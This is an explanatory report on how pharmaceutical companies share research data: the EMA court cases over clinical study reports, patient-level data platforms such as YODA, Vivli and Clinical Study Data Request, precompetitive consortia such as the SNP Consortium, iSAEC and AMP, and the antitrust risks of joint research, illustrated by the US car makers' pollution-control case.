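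The broker's main weakness is that one serious breach could expose every member's compounds. The Lead Factory encrypted data transfers and backups and gave only a few people administrative access, but the members still depended on BIOVIA, the software company that hosted the database. In MELLODDY, by contrast, an attacker who broke into one company's account would have found only that company's data.

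However, a broker can look at the data and notice mistakes, while in MELLODDY nobody outside a company could check its records. The companies did follow a common manual when preparing their data, and MELLODDY avoided the adiponectin team's trouble with mismatched tests by treating every test as a separate task. Hiding each company's adjustments also made it hard to measure who had contributed most, which would matter if the members wanted to sell the model and divide the income.

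The broker is also better at answering unexpected questions, such as whether the compounds the liver test missed were chemically related. In a federated project, the companies would have to design and approve a new calculation, and might decide the answer would reveal too much.

Federated learning is probably the safer choice for a consortium that only wants better predictions, if its members can afford the engineering. A consortium that wants to find a new drug needs a broker at some stage, because a chemist cannot develop a compound without knowing what it is. It could use federated models to choose promising compounds, then ask their owners through the broker to release a few.

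## Releasing patient-level trial data

For years drug companies guarded their trial patients' records about as closely as their secret compounds, which they let rivals use only under code numbers. In 2013 two companies went to court to stop a regulator from releasing reports on trials of drugs that were already on sale. *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* (Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, 2022) found that by 2021 the 20 largest companies whose trials it covered all had a public policy on sharing patient records. However, the companies mostly share these records with academics, under terms that stop competitors from using them.

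### Study reports and patient records

A clinical study report is a long document on a trial's design, methods and results that companies submit to regulators when they apply to sell a drug. Patient-level data are the underlying records of each person's age, dose, test results and side effects. Suppose a company reports that 12 of the 400 people who took a drug showed signs of liver injury. A researcher with the patient-level data might find that ten of the 12 were also taking the same painkiller. She could also redo the company's calculations or combine the data with those from other trials.

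The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, publishes reports but not patient-level data sets. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency releases the company's summaries, the study reports and three appendices: the trial protocol, a sample of the form used to record a patient's details, and a description of the statistical methods.

### The pressure to disclose

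Doctors and researchers mostly had to rely on journal articles, but companies did not publish every trial and some articles were misleading. The best-known example is the article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) recounts that independent researchers eventually re-analysed the patient data and contradicted the original article.

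Researchers at the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had been trying since 2009 to examine Roche's data on the flu drug Tamiflu, according to BMJ's *GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data*. The journal ran its own campaign for the release of anonymised patient data. GSK backed another campaign, AllTrials, in February 2013 and promised to publish its clinical study reports.

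Medtronic, which makes medical devices, had already tried giving its data to outsiders. In 2011 it asked Yale University to commission two independent analyses of every trial, published or not, of a protein it sold to help bones fuse after spinal surgery. This began the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. After the analyses came out in June 2013, other researchers could apply for the same data.

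The EMA had moved too. In November 2010 it decided to release the documents it held to people who asked for them.

### AbbVie and InterMune go to court

In 2012 the EMA received a request for three study reports on Humira, AbbVie's drug for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. The agency agreed in January 2013 to release them, but AbbVie asked the EU's General Court to block the release, arguing that the reports were entirely confidential. InterMune brought a similar case over its lung drug Esbriet. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2013), the request for InterMune's data came from a competitor, so the company had some reason to worry.

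On 25 April 2013 the court's president temporarily blocked both releases. The EMA's lawyers then warned that other companies might sue, and the agency began refusing requests for trial data on approved drugs in general, as BMJ's *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013) reported. In November a judge of the higher EU court overturned the order in AbbVie's case because AbbVie had not shown which specific information would cause it serious and irreparable damage.

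AbbVie dropped its lawsuits in April 2014, after the EMA agreed to black out parts of the reports. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, was not convinced that all the redactions were necessary and sent the agency 75 questions about them. The Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* gives some of the answers. The EMA had hidden details of how AbbVie stored and shipped blood samples, lot numbers that could show where and when the company made a batch, and tables it was using to develop new doses.

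The Ombudsman accepted that a study report could reveal plans for future products. But none of the documents was newer than 2007, and AbbVie had given only general reasons for secrecy. She wanted the EMA to obtain enough evidence to check that a development programme existed and was sensitive, and thought that even then the public interest in health information would usually justify disclosure. By the end of her inquiry, the EMA had released most of the hidden text in response to later requests. AbbVie had first claimed that three whole reports were confidential, which suggests that authorities should check a company's initial claim before accepting it.

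The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the main legal question on 22 January 2020. PTC Therapeutics had tried to keep secret a study report on its drug Translarna, and MSD Animal Health had tried to do the same with toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, a competitor wanted the document in PTC's case too.

Both companies lost. *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that the EMA may presume that a type of document is confidential but does not have to. Before the agency decides, a company that objects must identify the sensitive passages and explain how their release would harm it. The companies also argued that disclosure would disrupt later decisions on generic copies of their drugs during the data exclusivity period, when the original trial data still have legal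 protection. The court answered that those would be separate decisions. It did not follow the advice of its Advocate General, according to *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020).

Companies can still protect real trade secrets in these reports, and the EMA had redacted some passages before either case began. The rulings cover only documents that the agency holds. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2023) reported that no US or EU regulation required companies to share patient-level data from their medicine trials.

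### Voluntary sharing, on the companies' terms

GSK opened the first company website for requesting patient-level data in May 2013. *Access to Patient-Level Data from GlaxoSmithKline Clinical Trials* (Nisen and Rockhold, 2013) describes the terms on behalf of the company. The site opened with about 200 trials that had started since 2007, including trials of both approved medicines and ones GSK had abandoned. GSK normally listed a trial once a journal had accepted its main results. It appointed a panel of outside experts to decide who could see the data.

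Two months later the American and European industry associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, announced joint principles for their members. Companies would share patient-level data on medicines approved in both the United States and the European Union with "qualified" researchers who needed the data for "legitimate research". RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, pointed out that each company could interpret these words differently. The only requirement for each review board was that it include people from outside the company. Doshi (2013) complained in *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood* that press reports had made the principles sound more progressive than they were.

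EFPIA and PhRMA wanted to head off stronger measures. SelectScience's *EFPIA and PhRMA Release Joint Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* reports that EFPIA's director called their joint principles "a responsible alternative" to other European proposals. PhRMA meanwhile objected to an FDA plan to release anonymised data, citing patients' privacy and competitive secrecy. Competitors can read any data a regulator publishes, whereas a request system lets someone screen the people asking for access.

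The principles took effect in January 2014, the same month GSK moved its trials to a joint website, Clinical Study Data Request, where researchers could apply to several companies at once. GSK (2014) said it eventually wanted an independent body to run such a system. Johnson & Johnson went further that year and gave Yale's YODA Project the final decision on requests for its data. The company also included older trials, which matter because many of the drugs patients take are old.

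The Institute of Medicine's 2015 report on sharing trial data defined sharing as giving individual participants' data to researchers outside the original team for independent scientific use (as cited in Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). A company that shares only summaries, or works only with chosen partners, would not meet that definition.

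Vivli, a nonprofit platform, opened in July 2018 as a neutral intermediary for companies and other organisations that run trials. AbbVie now accepts data requests through it, as long as the trial is not part of a current or planned application to a regulator. The industry revised its principles in 2023 to mention shared platforms and to require that reviewers always include people independent of the company.

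The EMA's own plans for patient-level data have stalled. In October 2014 it announced that it would proactively publish clinical reports from new drug applications submitted from January 2015. It planned to publish patient-level data as a second step but never set a date. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the agency had to move from London to Amsterdam, and it suspended publication for all except COVID-19 products. It later resumed publication, and in May 2025 it extended the policy to more types of application. According to Certara, a company that advises drug makers, the extension does not currently cover patient-level data.

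### From application to analysis

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to know whether one of Johnson & Johnson's arthritis drugs works less well in heavier patients. Under the YODA procedure that Ross and colleagues describe, her request would go through these steps:

1. She finds the trials on YODA's public list, takes a short training course, and submits a proposal with her question, methods and team.
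2. Reviewers at Yale assess the proposal without seeing her name or who funds her. They ask whether the question is useful and whether the data can answer it.
3. Johnson & Johnson, which does not see her name either, checks whether it has the right data, whether it can anonymise them, and whether it has already done a similar analysis. Yale then decides.
4. Her hospital signs a data-use agreement with Yale. She has one year of access, which Yale can renew, and may use the data only for the study she proposed. She must not copy them, try to identify patients, or use them in a lawsuit or for commercial purposes.
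5. Johnson & Johnson anonymises the data, if it has not already done so for someone else.
6. She logs in to a secure system and does her analysis there. The system does not let her download patients' records.
7. She reports her results to Yale, which posts a summary whether or not a journal publishes them. If she finds a notable safety problem, she must tell Johnson & Johnson, which has a legal duty to inform regulators.

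Nisen and Rockhold explain that GSK anonymises its data by removing names and free-text notes, giving each patient a new code, and replacing dates of birth with ages. It also shifts the other dates. For example, moving every date in a patient's record back 37 days makes it harder to match her to a hospital's admissions, but keeps the number of days between her first dose and a rash the same. GSK then destroys the key that links the new codes to the original records.

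The ban on commercial use keeps these data away from competitors, but Ross and colleagues, who include staff from Yale, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, admit that it remains unclear what counts as commercial use. GSK's rule on inventions was more specific, at least in 2013. Researchers kept the rights to anything they invented with its data, but GSK could use the invention for free.

Researchers had trouble adding data from other companies' trials to the secure system, though they need such data to compare or combine drugs. Some lost work when programs closed unexpectedly. By August 2018, researchers had given up on 19 of the 82 projects with access to Johnson & Johnson data because they lacked time or the statistical skills to work in the system.

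Medtronic had used a simpler method, sending researchers the files. Nobody reported an improper release of data under either system, but Medtronic received only four requests, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the stricter method is necessary.

### How often researchers get data

The three main platforms publish figures on their use. The latest figures for YODA come from Clinical Leader (2025), those for Clinical Study Data Request from its *Metrics* page, and those for Vivli from Vivli itself.

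| Platform | Date | Requests | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | January 2025 | Total not given | 431 | 157 |
| Clinical Study Data Request | Spring 2024 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

Vivli has grown quickly. By November 2022, it had received about 621 requests, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). It now lists 8,711 studies from 59 contributors.

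Denials are a poor measure of how many requests fail. Vivli has recorded 281 denials but 865 withdrawals by researchers, or 39% of all requests. Some researchers may have changed their minds, and others may have given up after long delays or learned that the data did not exist. Vivli publishes a list of denied requests with the company and the reason, which is more than the public can learn about projects that a consortium's steering committee turned down.

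In an independent test of the system, Siebert and colleagues asked sponsors for the data from 62 trials, chosen at random from those behind new EU drug approvals between 2017 and 2019. They received usable data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. In all ten, their re-analysis agreed with the company's main conclusions. Companies may be more willing to share trials with solid results, though, so these ten are weak evidence about the other 52.

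Hopkins and colleagues had more success with cancer drugs. They started with 203 trials of drugs for solid tumours. Companies had said 91 of these were open to requests, and the team obtained data for 70, which is 77% of the 91 but only 34% of the 203. The median wait was 123 days.

Access has probably improved over time. *Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies* (Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich, 2018) examined company trials that leading medical journals published in late 2015. Two years after publication, data were available for nine of 61 trials, and none of the nine was a cancer trial. When Modi and colleagues asked about 304 trials behind cancer drugs approved in the United States, companies said 136 (45%) were open to requests. The samples differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

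Companies also compare well on sharing data with other organisations that run trials. Hopkins and colleagues cite a study of Alzheimer's disease and diabetes trials in which researchers obtained data from 26 of 78 company trials but from none of the 30 trials with public or unknown funding.

### Which data stay closed

Modi and colleagues asked companies why patient-level data from 168 of the cancer trials were unavailable. Of these trials, 89 were still running and 21 had finished but were under embargo. Twelve involved a drug that had not been approved in both the United States and Europe or was still under review. Other reasons included early-stage trials outside a company's policy and patients' consent forms that did not allow sharing.

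A trial can keep running for years after its main results are known, because researchers continue to follow the patients. For 109 of the 115 drugs in the audit, the official prescribing information included results from an unfinished trial. Doctors were using those results to treat patients while outside researchers could not check them. Modi and colleagues want companies to release the data behind these results as soon as a drug is approved, and to continue the follow-up separately. This seems reasonable, since the main result is public by then.

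Roche waits at least 18 months after the last patient's final visit before sharing patient-level data. The delay gives a company's own scientists time to publish first and protects any plans to use the drug for other diseases. It is longest for new drugs, which doctors have the least experience with and for which independent checks would be most useful.

Commercial value also seems to matter. Companies offered data from 35% of trials of the ten best-selling cancer drugs, compared with 49% for the rest. This may be partly because successful drugs have more trials in progress. Fewer than one in ten trials of Merck's pembrolizumab were open to data requests in 2021, but Borfitz reported that the Vol-PACT project had received scans from trials of the drug. Merck may find it easier to supply data for a purpose it has agreed to than to let outsiders choose the question.

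### Objections and replies

The companies' most common public objection was patient privacy. Nisen and Rockhold warned that someone could identify a patient by combining anonymised records with other information. The risk is real, especially in rare diseases, where a trial may have only a few dozen patients, but it does not explain most of the secrecy. By August 2018 researchers had asked about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials that were not on YODA's list, and 83 of them were unavailable. The company did not cite inadequate anonymisation as the reason for any of the 83.

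Privacy measures can also damage the data. In 12 of the 70 cancer trials that Hopkins and colleagues obtained, companies had removed some information on side effects, such as rare events or their standard medical names. A rare event may help identify a patient, but detecting rare harms is one of the main reasons to combine trials. Hopkins and colleagues question whether removing this information was appropriate. Companies have tried to agree on better methods through TransCelerate, which set up a joint project on redacting reports and anonymising patient data.

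Nisen and Rockhold also feared that poor analyses would cause false alarms about safe drugs or false hopes about useless ones. Reviewing proposals in advance reduces this danger, but companies have an interest in rejecting awkward questions. Hopkins and colleagues did not get data from 21 of the trials they requested. In seven cases the company had doubts about their statistics, and in four it thought the analysis would repeat public information. The companies made all 11 decisions without an independent panel.

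So far, most researchers have used the data to answer new questions, and few to challenge companies' findings. Among 88 publications from the three platforms, Siebert and colleagues found only three re-analyses of an original trial. One contradicted the original article, another suggested that it had overstated the treatment's benefit, and the third agreed with it.

Companies have more reason to fear helping competitors through published reports than through request systems, since competitors did ask for the InterMune and PTC documents. Clinical Study Data Request had stopped only two of its 757 proposals because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. Competitors probably know about the restrictions and do not apply. The EU courts let a company keep a passage out of a published report if it can explain the harm, which seems fair.

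Sharing also costs money. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a think tank, reports that Johnson & Johnson considers its spending on YODA substantial, and researchers pay nothing. YODA kept the cost down by preparing many data sets only on request. Medtronic stopped offering its data in 2015 because it had received no requests since January 2014. A small company with one product might reasonably object to preparing data that nobody wants, but it could still list its trials and prepare the data only if someone asks.

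### Why control groups came first

Companies have been most willing to give up control over data from control groups, the patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison. Project Data Sphere, a platform for cancer research, lets qualified researchers download data to their own computers. Its 14 industry contributors mostly supply control-group data. In 2013, GSK offered data from complete trials, but only inside its closed system.

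Records from a control group show how a disease develops without the new drug. A competitor learns little about the product from them because they do not show whether it works or what side effects it causes, but they are still useful to other scientists. One team used YODA to combine the placebo groups from trials of infliximab, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, and studied how obesity affected the patients.

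Competitors have a more direct use for these data, because every company that tests a drug for the same disease needs a similar control group. Suppose a company plans a trial with 300 patients on its new drug and 300 on a placebo. If it has reliable records from earlier placebo patients, it may need to recruit only 150 patients for the placebo group. Fewer people receive a placebo, and the trial may finish sooner.

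TransCelerate's members pooled placebo and standard-treatment data for this reason. TransCelerate's chief executive, Dalvir Gill, said in 2016 that sharing about 30 databases had allowed one large study to be cancelled and had halved the number of patients in another (Brennan, 2016, *TransCelerate Progress on Trial Efficiencies Unimpeded by Pharma Regulators*). Gill could not name the cancelled study because the information was proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much the shared data contributed.

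Using control groups from old trials can also make a drug look better than it is. If general care has improved since those trials, new patients will do better than the old ones even if the drug does nothing. Researchers therefore need to know when and where each trial took place and which patients it accepted, but anonymisation may remove these details. Combining data so that nobody can tell which company supplied them, as the Biomarkers Consortium does, would make the details even harder to recover.

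Control-group data is also more sensitive when a trial compares a company's drug with a competitor's, because it includes data on the competitor's product. The competitor might object to sharing those records even if the company that ran the trial is happy to. Placebo groups avoid this problem, though their data can still reveal a company's plans while the trial is recruiting.

Control-group data are least useful for showing whether a new drug is dangerous. If 3 of 300 placebo patients have a heart attack, researchers know roughly how many to expect without the drug, but they need the records of treated patients to see whether the drug raises the risk. Project Data Sphere had data from only two of the 91 cancer trials that Hopkins and colleagues requested, and both datasets covered only the control group.

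## Moving the boundary as the science matured

The release of trial records was part of a longer change in what drug companies would share. In 1999 they pooled money for a map of differences in human DNA. Fifteen years later, ten of them were jointly searching for molecules that their next drugs might act on. Contreras and Vertinsky use three consortia from this period to show that joint research moved closer to products. They chose these cases to illustrate the trend, so the real history was probably less orderly.

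### Keeping DNA data free of patents

The SNP Consortium grew out of an earlier fight over who would own human DNA data. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) traces that fight to 1991, when Craig Venter, a biologist at the NIH, found a quick way to identify genes by reading a short fragment of each. He could process almost 100 a day. The NIH applied for patents on more than 2,700 fragments and on the genes they came from, which nobody had yet studied. New companies soon did the same on a larger scale, and by early 1994 one of them, Incyte, said it had applied for patents on 40,000 sequences.

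Drug companies feared they would need licences from many owners before they could sell a medicine. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one company's collection of gene fragments. Merck instead gave university researchers an initial $10 million in 1994 to produce similar fragments and publish them, so that nobody could own them.

The SNP Consortium applied Merck's approach to SNPs. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories had announced that it would invest up to $45 million in private SNP databases and patents. Two months later, a US government advisory council decided to create a public collection during a discussion led by Alan Williamson, a Merck vice president.

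The consortium's original target was 300,000 SNPs. *Openness as infrastructure* puts the final total at 1.8 million and the contributions at more than $50 million. Members got no early access to the map, but each company kept its own research using the map private and could patent any resulting test or drug. The consortium's chief executive, its only employee, did not work for any member.

### How defensive patenting worked

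Publishing a discovery should stop other people from patenting it, because a patent requires something new. But US patent examiners found it inconvenient to search databases outside their own office, and it was often hard to prove when data had first appeared in one. According to Contreras and Vertinsky, the SNP Consortium therefore took these steps:

1. Its contracts barred the university researchers who found the SNPs from patenting them.
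2. It released the SNPs to public databases.
3. It filed patent applications describing every newly mapped SNP. This gave each one an official date and put it in the patent office's own records.
4. It never let an application become a patent. At first it converted applications into a type of registration that only published their contents. After Congress changed the law in 1999, the patent office published applications after 18 months, and the consortium could then abandon them.

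Suppose the consortium filed a patent application on a SNP in June, and a biotechnology company filed one on the same SNP in September. The examiner would probably find the consortium's application and reject the company's.

The method was most useful while the patent office was freely granting patents on DNA fragments. In 2001 the office began to require a "substantial" use for a claimed sequence, and in 2005 an appeals court refused a patent on fragments of maize DNA because nobody knew what the genes did. By then, Sturdy reports, even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well publish their SNPs.

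### Reactions to drugs already on sale

The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium (iSAEC) studied the harm that approved drugs do to some patients, which was a more awkward subject for its members. If the consortium found a gene that raises the risk of liver failure from a particular drug, doctors might stop prescribing the drug, or they might start testing patients for the gene and prescribe the drug with more confidence. The drug's maker could not know in advance which would happen.

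Members shared the cost of collecting cases and DNA, and published the genetic results. Because the consortium studied approved drugs, members did not need to discuss the safety of drugs still in development. They could also patent later inventions that built on the findings.

The consortium copied the SNP Consortium's defensive patenting. It also extended the restrictions to outsiders, requiring anyone who used its data to agree not to patent the genetic markers or anything else that would block access to them. Its leaders thought this openness would also reduce antitrust concerns. Because openness doesn't limit what members tell one another in meetings, the consortium also banned them from exchanging competitive information and had its lawyer attend board meetings.

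iSAEC also expanded in stages. Six drug companies paid for a preliminary research programme, and three more joined with the Wellcome Trust once it was complete. The later members could therefore see how the rules worked before they accepted them.

### Looking for drug targets together

The Accelerating Medicines Partnership (AMP) began in February 2014, after more than two years of negotiation. The NIH committed $121.5 million over five years, ten drug companies $110.6 million and patient groups $1.6 million. The partners planned to look for targets and biomarkers in Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. Alzheimer's received most of the money.

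The line moved towards research that companies compete over, rather than steadily from early research to late research. AMP worked on choosing targets, which happens at the start of drug development, a much earlier stage than iSAEC's work. But a company that picks the right target first can gain years on its rivals.

AMP's members agreed to share data, tissue and blood samples with one another and the public. The Alzheimer's project also planned to take compounds supplied by participants and test them against new targets. Each company would develop drugs separately and could use AMP's findings in its private programmes only after AMP had published them. AMP's agreements are confidential, so these terms come from public statements and press reports.

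The publication rule is meant to deny members a head start over everyone else, but it is hard to enforce. A company scientist who sees a promising result in March can't make herself forget it. If her company sets its research budget in June, she may already favour that target, though AMP won't publish the result until September. Publishing quickly would protect outsiders better than a promise not to use the result.

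The NIH said AMP should not raise antitrust concerns, because the research was early and the results would be free. That reasoning leaves out the danger that ten large companies will all pursue the same few targets. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, wanted to stop companies from "chasing duds", but the companies may disagree about which targets are duds, and one that disagrees with the rest may be right.

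Companies working separately do not necessarily try different approaches either. In C&I's *Affordable drugs, faster* (2018), Chas Bountra of the University of Oxford, a former head of biology at GlaxoSmithKline, complained that companies often pursue the same targets in secret. He cited amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, on which several companies had spent billions of dollars without yet producing a treatment. AMP could at least help companies abandon a shared mistake sooner.

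### Arch2POCM and the missing buyer

Arch2POCM would have moved the line much further. Its backers, who met in April 2011, proposed treating all research through phase II, the mid-stage trials in patients, as precompetitive, with no patents or limits on access to data. They wanted to find out whether acting on an untried target helps patients. Companies could then have competed to make the best drugs for the targets that worked.

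The project did not go ahead as proposed, and none of its backers seems to have published the reason. The most plausible explanation is Stephen Eck's objection that nobody would pay for the final trials of a drug that was already generic, but he was speaking generally and before the 2011 meeting. Later projects give some indirect evidence about whether he was right.

M4K Pharma, a Canadian company that began work in 2017 on a rare brain cancer in children, tried to develop a drug openly and without patents. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* (Morgan, Roberts and colleagues, 2018), written by people from the company and its partners, argues that patents are not essential, because regulators also protect a new drug by refusing, for a time, to let makers of generic copies rely on its trial data. This protection normally lasts five years in the United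 States and ten in the European Union, while a drug's main patent typically leaves eight to twelve years of exclusive sales. At least 26 new drugs reached the US market with this protection and no listed patents.

Eck was therefore too pessimistic in saying that a successful drug would immediately become generic. But regulatory protection starts only when a drug is approved, so while one company pays for a large final trial, another could use the same open data to win approval first. M4K planned to publish its data while reserving the right to use them in applications to regulators. Morgan and colleagues also wanted governments to protect open data before approval, which suggests they saw the same gap.

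The COVID Moonshot, an open project to develop an antiviral drug, had trouble at this stage. *Enabling equitable and affordable access to novel therapeutics for pandemic preparedness* reports that working without patents attracted collaborators quickly and avoided long contract negotiations. Some manufacturers later stayed away, however, because other companies might develop the same drug in parallel. To reassure partners, the project kept the structure of its chosen compound secret until clinical trials had started. Openness had worked well during laboratory research, but the project became less open just before clinical trials, the stage that Arch2POCM had wanted to make open.

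Other groups have not shared the drug itself. The Structural Genomics Consortium gives away research tools without patenting them and leaves trials to individual companies. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* describes ten trials that followed open research of this kind, nine of them registered by small biotechnology companies or start-ups.

In Europe, 39 partners worked together to find suitable volunteers for early Alzheimer's trials. According to *The European Prevention of Alzheimer's Dementia Programme*, the €64 million project collected data in advance, including data on people's memory, genes and amyloid levels. Drug companies could then invite people who already met a trial's requirements. This removed a cost they all faced without making anyone's drug public.

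### Current projects

On 19 May 2026 the Critical Path Institute (2026) launched a coalition to speed up the use of alternatives to animal testing, such as computer models and organ chips (small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ). The founding members are seven developers of such tools and a patient foundation, not rival drug companies.

The developers will share what they have learned about getting regulators to accept their tools, and will help write a common framework for the evidence required. Drug Target Review (2026) reports that inconsistent standards have held back acceptance. The announcement gives no rules on confidentiality or antitrust. Presumably the developers' device designs and dealings with customers will stay private.

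This is a new position for the line, because here the toolmakers themselves are sharing the route to regulatory approval and keeping their products.

The founders could write a standard that suits their own devices and is hard for a newcomer to meet. C-Path calls itself a neutral convener, but it wants the coalition to present a single position to regulators, and it gets 56% of its funding from the FDA. Someone who represents neither the founders nor C-Path should check that the framework does not favour a particular design.

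The Biomarkers Consortium has taken on a more direct comparison of products. *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery* describes its work comparing the leading blood tests for signs of Alzheimer's disease. A company whose test does badly could lose business, so makers of tumour-cell tests might have resisted a similar comparison.

AMP has meanwhile added new diseases and now has to make its data easy to use. In December 2025, the health technology company Verily (2025) announced a two-year, $9.2 million extension of NIH funding for a platform to search and analyse data from AMP's projects.

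### Why companies moved the line

Several explanations are plausible, but they fit different cases:

| Explanation | SNP Consortium | iSAEC | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of other people's patents | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Methods had become routine | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Regulators wanted shared evidence | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Research costs had risen | Partial | Partial | Partial |
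| Every company was failing | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| The information had lost its value | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Sturdy argues that the large drug companies put DNA data in the public domain to keep biotechnology companies from gaining power over them. The timing supports this, since drug companies had refused in the 1960s and 1970s to develop government-owned inventions without exclusive rights, and they began paying for public data only when other companies started to claim it. Williamson defended Merck's project by calling research tools "pre-competitive" for drug companies, though Incyte was trying to make money from the same kind of data.

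This explanation depends partly on the methods having become routine. Once machines could identify genes by the thousand, a drug company gained little from doing the work itself but could lose a lot if someone else owned the results. The explanation fits iSAEC less well, because iSAEC needed rare cases from many hospitals more than it needed protection from patents.

Regulators probably had more influence on safety research. The FDA started its Critical Path Initiative in 2004, and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium and iSAEC followed within three years. The FDA's acceptance of shared kidney tests in 2008 then showed companies that such work could be worthwhile. But regulators didn't need a SNP map to approve a drug, so their influence can't explain how the sharing began.

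Rising costs are the least useful explanation for where companies drew the line, although companies cite them most often. The productivity of drug research had been falling since 1950, long before companies formed these consortia. If cost were the main reason, companies should also have been especially keen to share late-stage trials, which are among the most expensive parts of drug development, but they mostly ran them separately.

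AMP fits the idea of shared failure best. Its founders chose diseases in which companies had already spent heavily and failed, so no company had much of a lead to protect. Bountra said almost nine in ten new molecules fail when first given to patients, because scientists do not understand the diseases well enough. A company facing those odds may gain more from understanding a disease better than it loses by sharing that knowledge with rivals.

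The suspicion that companies share only what has lost its value is more convincing for old compounds than for new data. *Exploring new uses for existing drugs* finds that most public-private partnerships to find new uses for drugs concentrate on shelved compounds that failed in trials for another disease. AMP's members, however, paid more than $110 million largely to produce new data. That does not show they shared their best existing data, and outsiders can't check because AMP's agreements are confidential.

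### What stayed private

Prices stayed off limits throughout, even for the antibody makers that shared details of factory capacity during the pandemic. Scientists rarely need a price to answer a research question, and price fixing is illegal however mature the science is.

Companies also kept their current pipeline plans separate. AMP's members can study a target together, but each decides alone whether to develop a drug for it. Plans become less sensitive with age, so a programme that a company abandoned ten years ago may be safe to discuss. A consortium can therefore relax its rules for old programmes while still keeping members' newer plans confidential.

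### Scheduling a review

Fixed terms give a consortium a natural time to reconsider its boundary. The SNP Consortium had a two-year term, and AMP's first projects had terms of three to five years, with milestones. But members can renew a project without re-examining what they share, so the agreement should require a separate review of the boundary.

Barrett (2023) notes in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* that companies disagree about where the line lies, and that C-Path has benefited from a research agenda that changes with the science. He also thinks a consortium needs a convener to manage its changing scope. William Spencer, a former head of the chip consortium SEMATECH, told the Institute of Medicine's July workshop that leaders must be willing to change a programme that isn't right and persuade its funders to accept the change.

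A consortium could put the following rules in its agreement:

- **Timing:** review the boundary every two years and before any renewal. Hold an earlier review if a regulator accepts a shared method, a large competitor joins, or the relevant law changes.
- **Private interviews:** antitrust counsel asks each company separately what it would now share and what it wants to withdraw. In a joint meeting, a company that suddenly wanted to withdraw a disease would be telling its rivals that it had started work on it.
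- **Independent advice:** someone from outside the companies assesses whether the change could leave patients with fewer competing drugs.
- **Default:** the old boundary stays unless members approve a written change.
- **Trial period:** members try a wider boundary on older or coded data first, and can narrow it again.

Suppose the liver-toxicity project from the illustrative scope clause holds its first review. Members can currently contribute coded results on a compound they privately abandoned only if they did so at least three years ago. Some scientists want to shorten the wait to one year because the test has missed injuries from a newer type of drug.

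Counsel asks each company in confidence how many compounds it would add if the three-year limit were shortened. If eight companies would add 40 compounds between them, the project could try the shorter limit for six months. If two companies would add three between them, the limit should stay at three years, because the other companies might guess whose compounds they were.

One company also tells counsel that it has just begun developing a drug for liver disease and wants to hold back results on related compounds. Counsel can agree without telling the others, as long as the rules have always let members withhold data without giving a reason. If companies had to give a reason each time, doing so would reveal the new programme.

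## How the boundary fails and what the warning signs are

No competition authority or court seems to have penalised a precompetitive drug research consortium, though nobody appears to have published a systematic search. The FTC's gene therapy case concerned a merger. The closest decided cases involve car makers that worked together on cleaner exhausts, and two drug companies that sold competing eye treatments.

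### What the lack of cases can show

The consortia may have obeyed the law. The best-known ones had antitrust rules in writing and lawyers to apply them. But many of their policies, agreements and minutes are private, so outsiders can much more easily find out that a rule exists than whether anyone followed it.

It is also possible that consortia do little harm. Many publish their results, and a better toxicity test helps companies outside the group too.

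But authorities may not have looked hard enough. In the car cases, the American companies' alleged scheme began by 1953, but the government did not sue until 1969. The European scheme ended in 2014, three years before inspectors arrived. The agencies closest to the drug research consortia, the FDA and the NIH, helped start several of them and do not enforce antitrust law. Patients also cannot complain about a drug that nobody developed. The lack of cases is therefore better evidence against open price fixing than against companies quietly doing less research.

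### The American car makers

Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported in 1969 that the US government had encouraged car makers to work together on antipollution devices. The Justice Department had just sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using that cooperation to hold the devices back. According to a later appeal ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), the government alleged that the companies had agreed to:

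- develop pollution-control equipment without competing
- assess outsiders' patents together, and insist that any licence one of them obtained be available to the others on equally good terms
- install equipment only on an agreed date, which they then postponed three times
- limit publicity about their research.

A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The civil case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, so the government never had to prove its allegations. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing.

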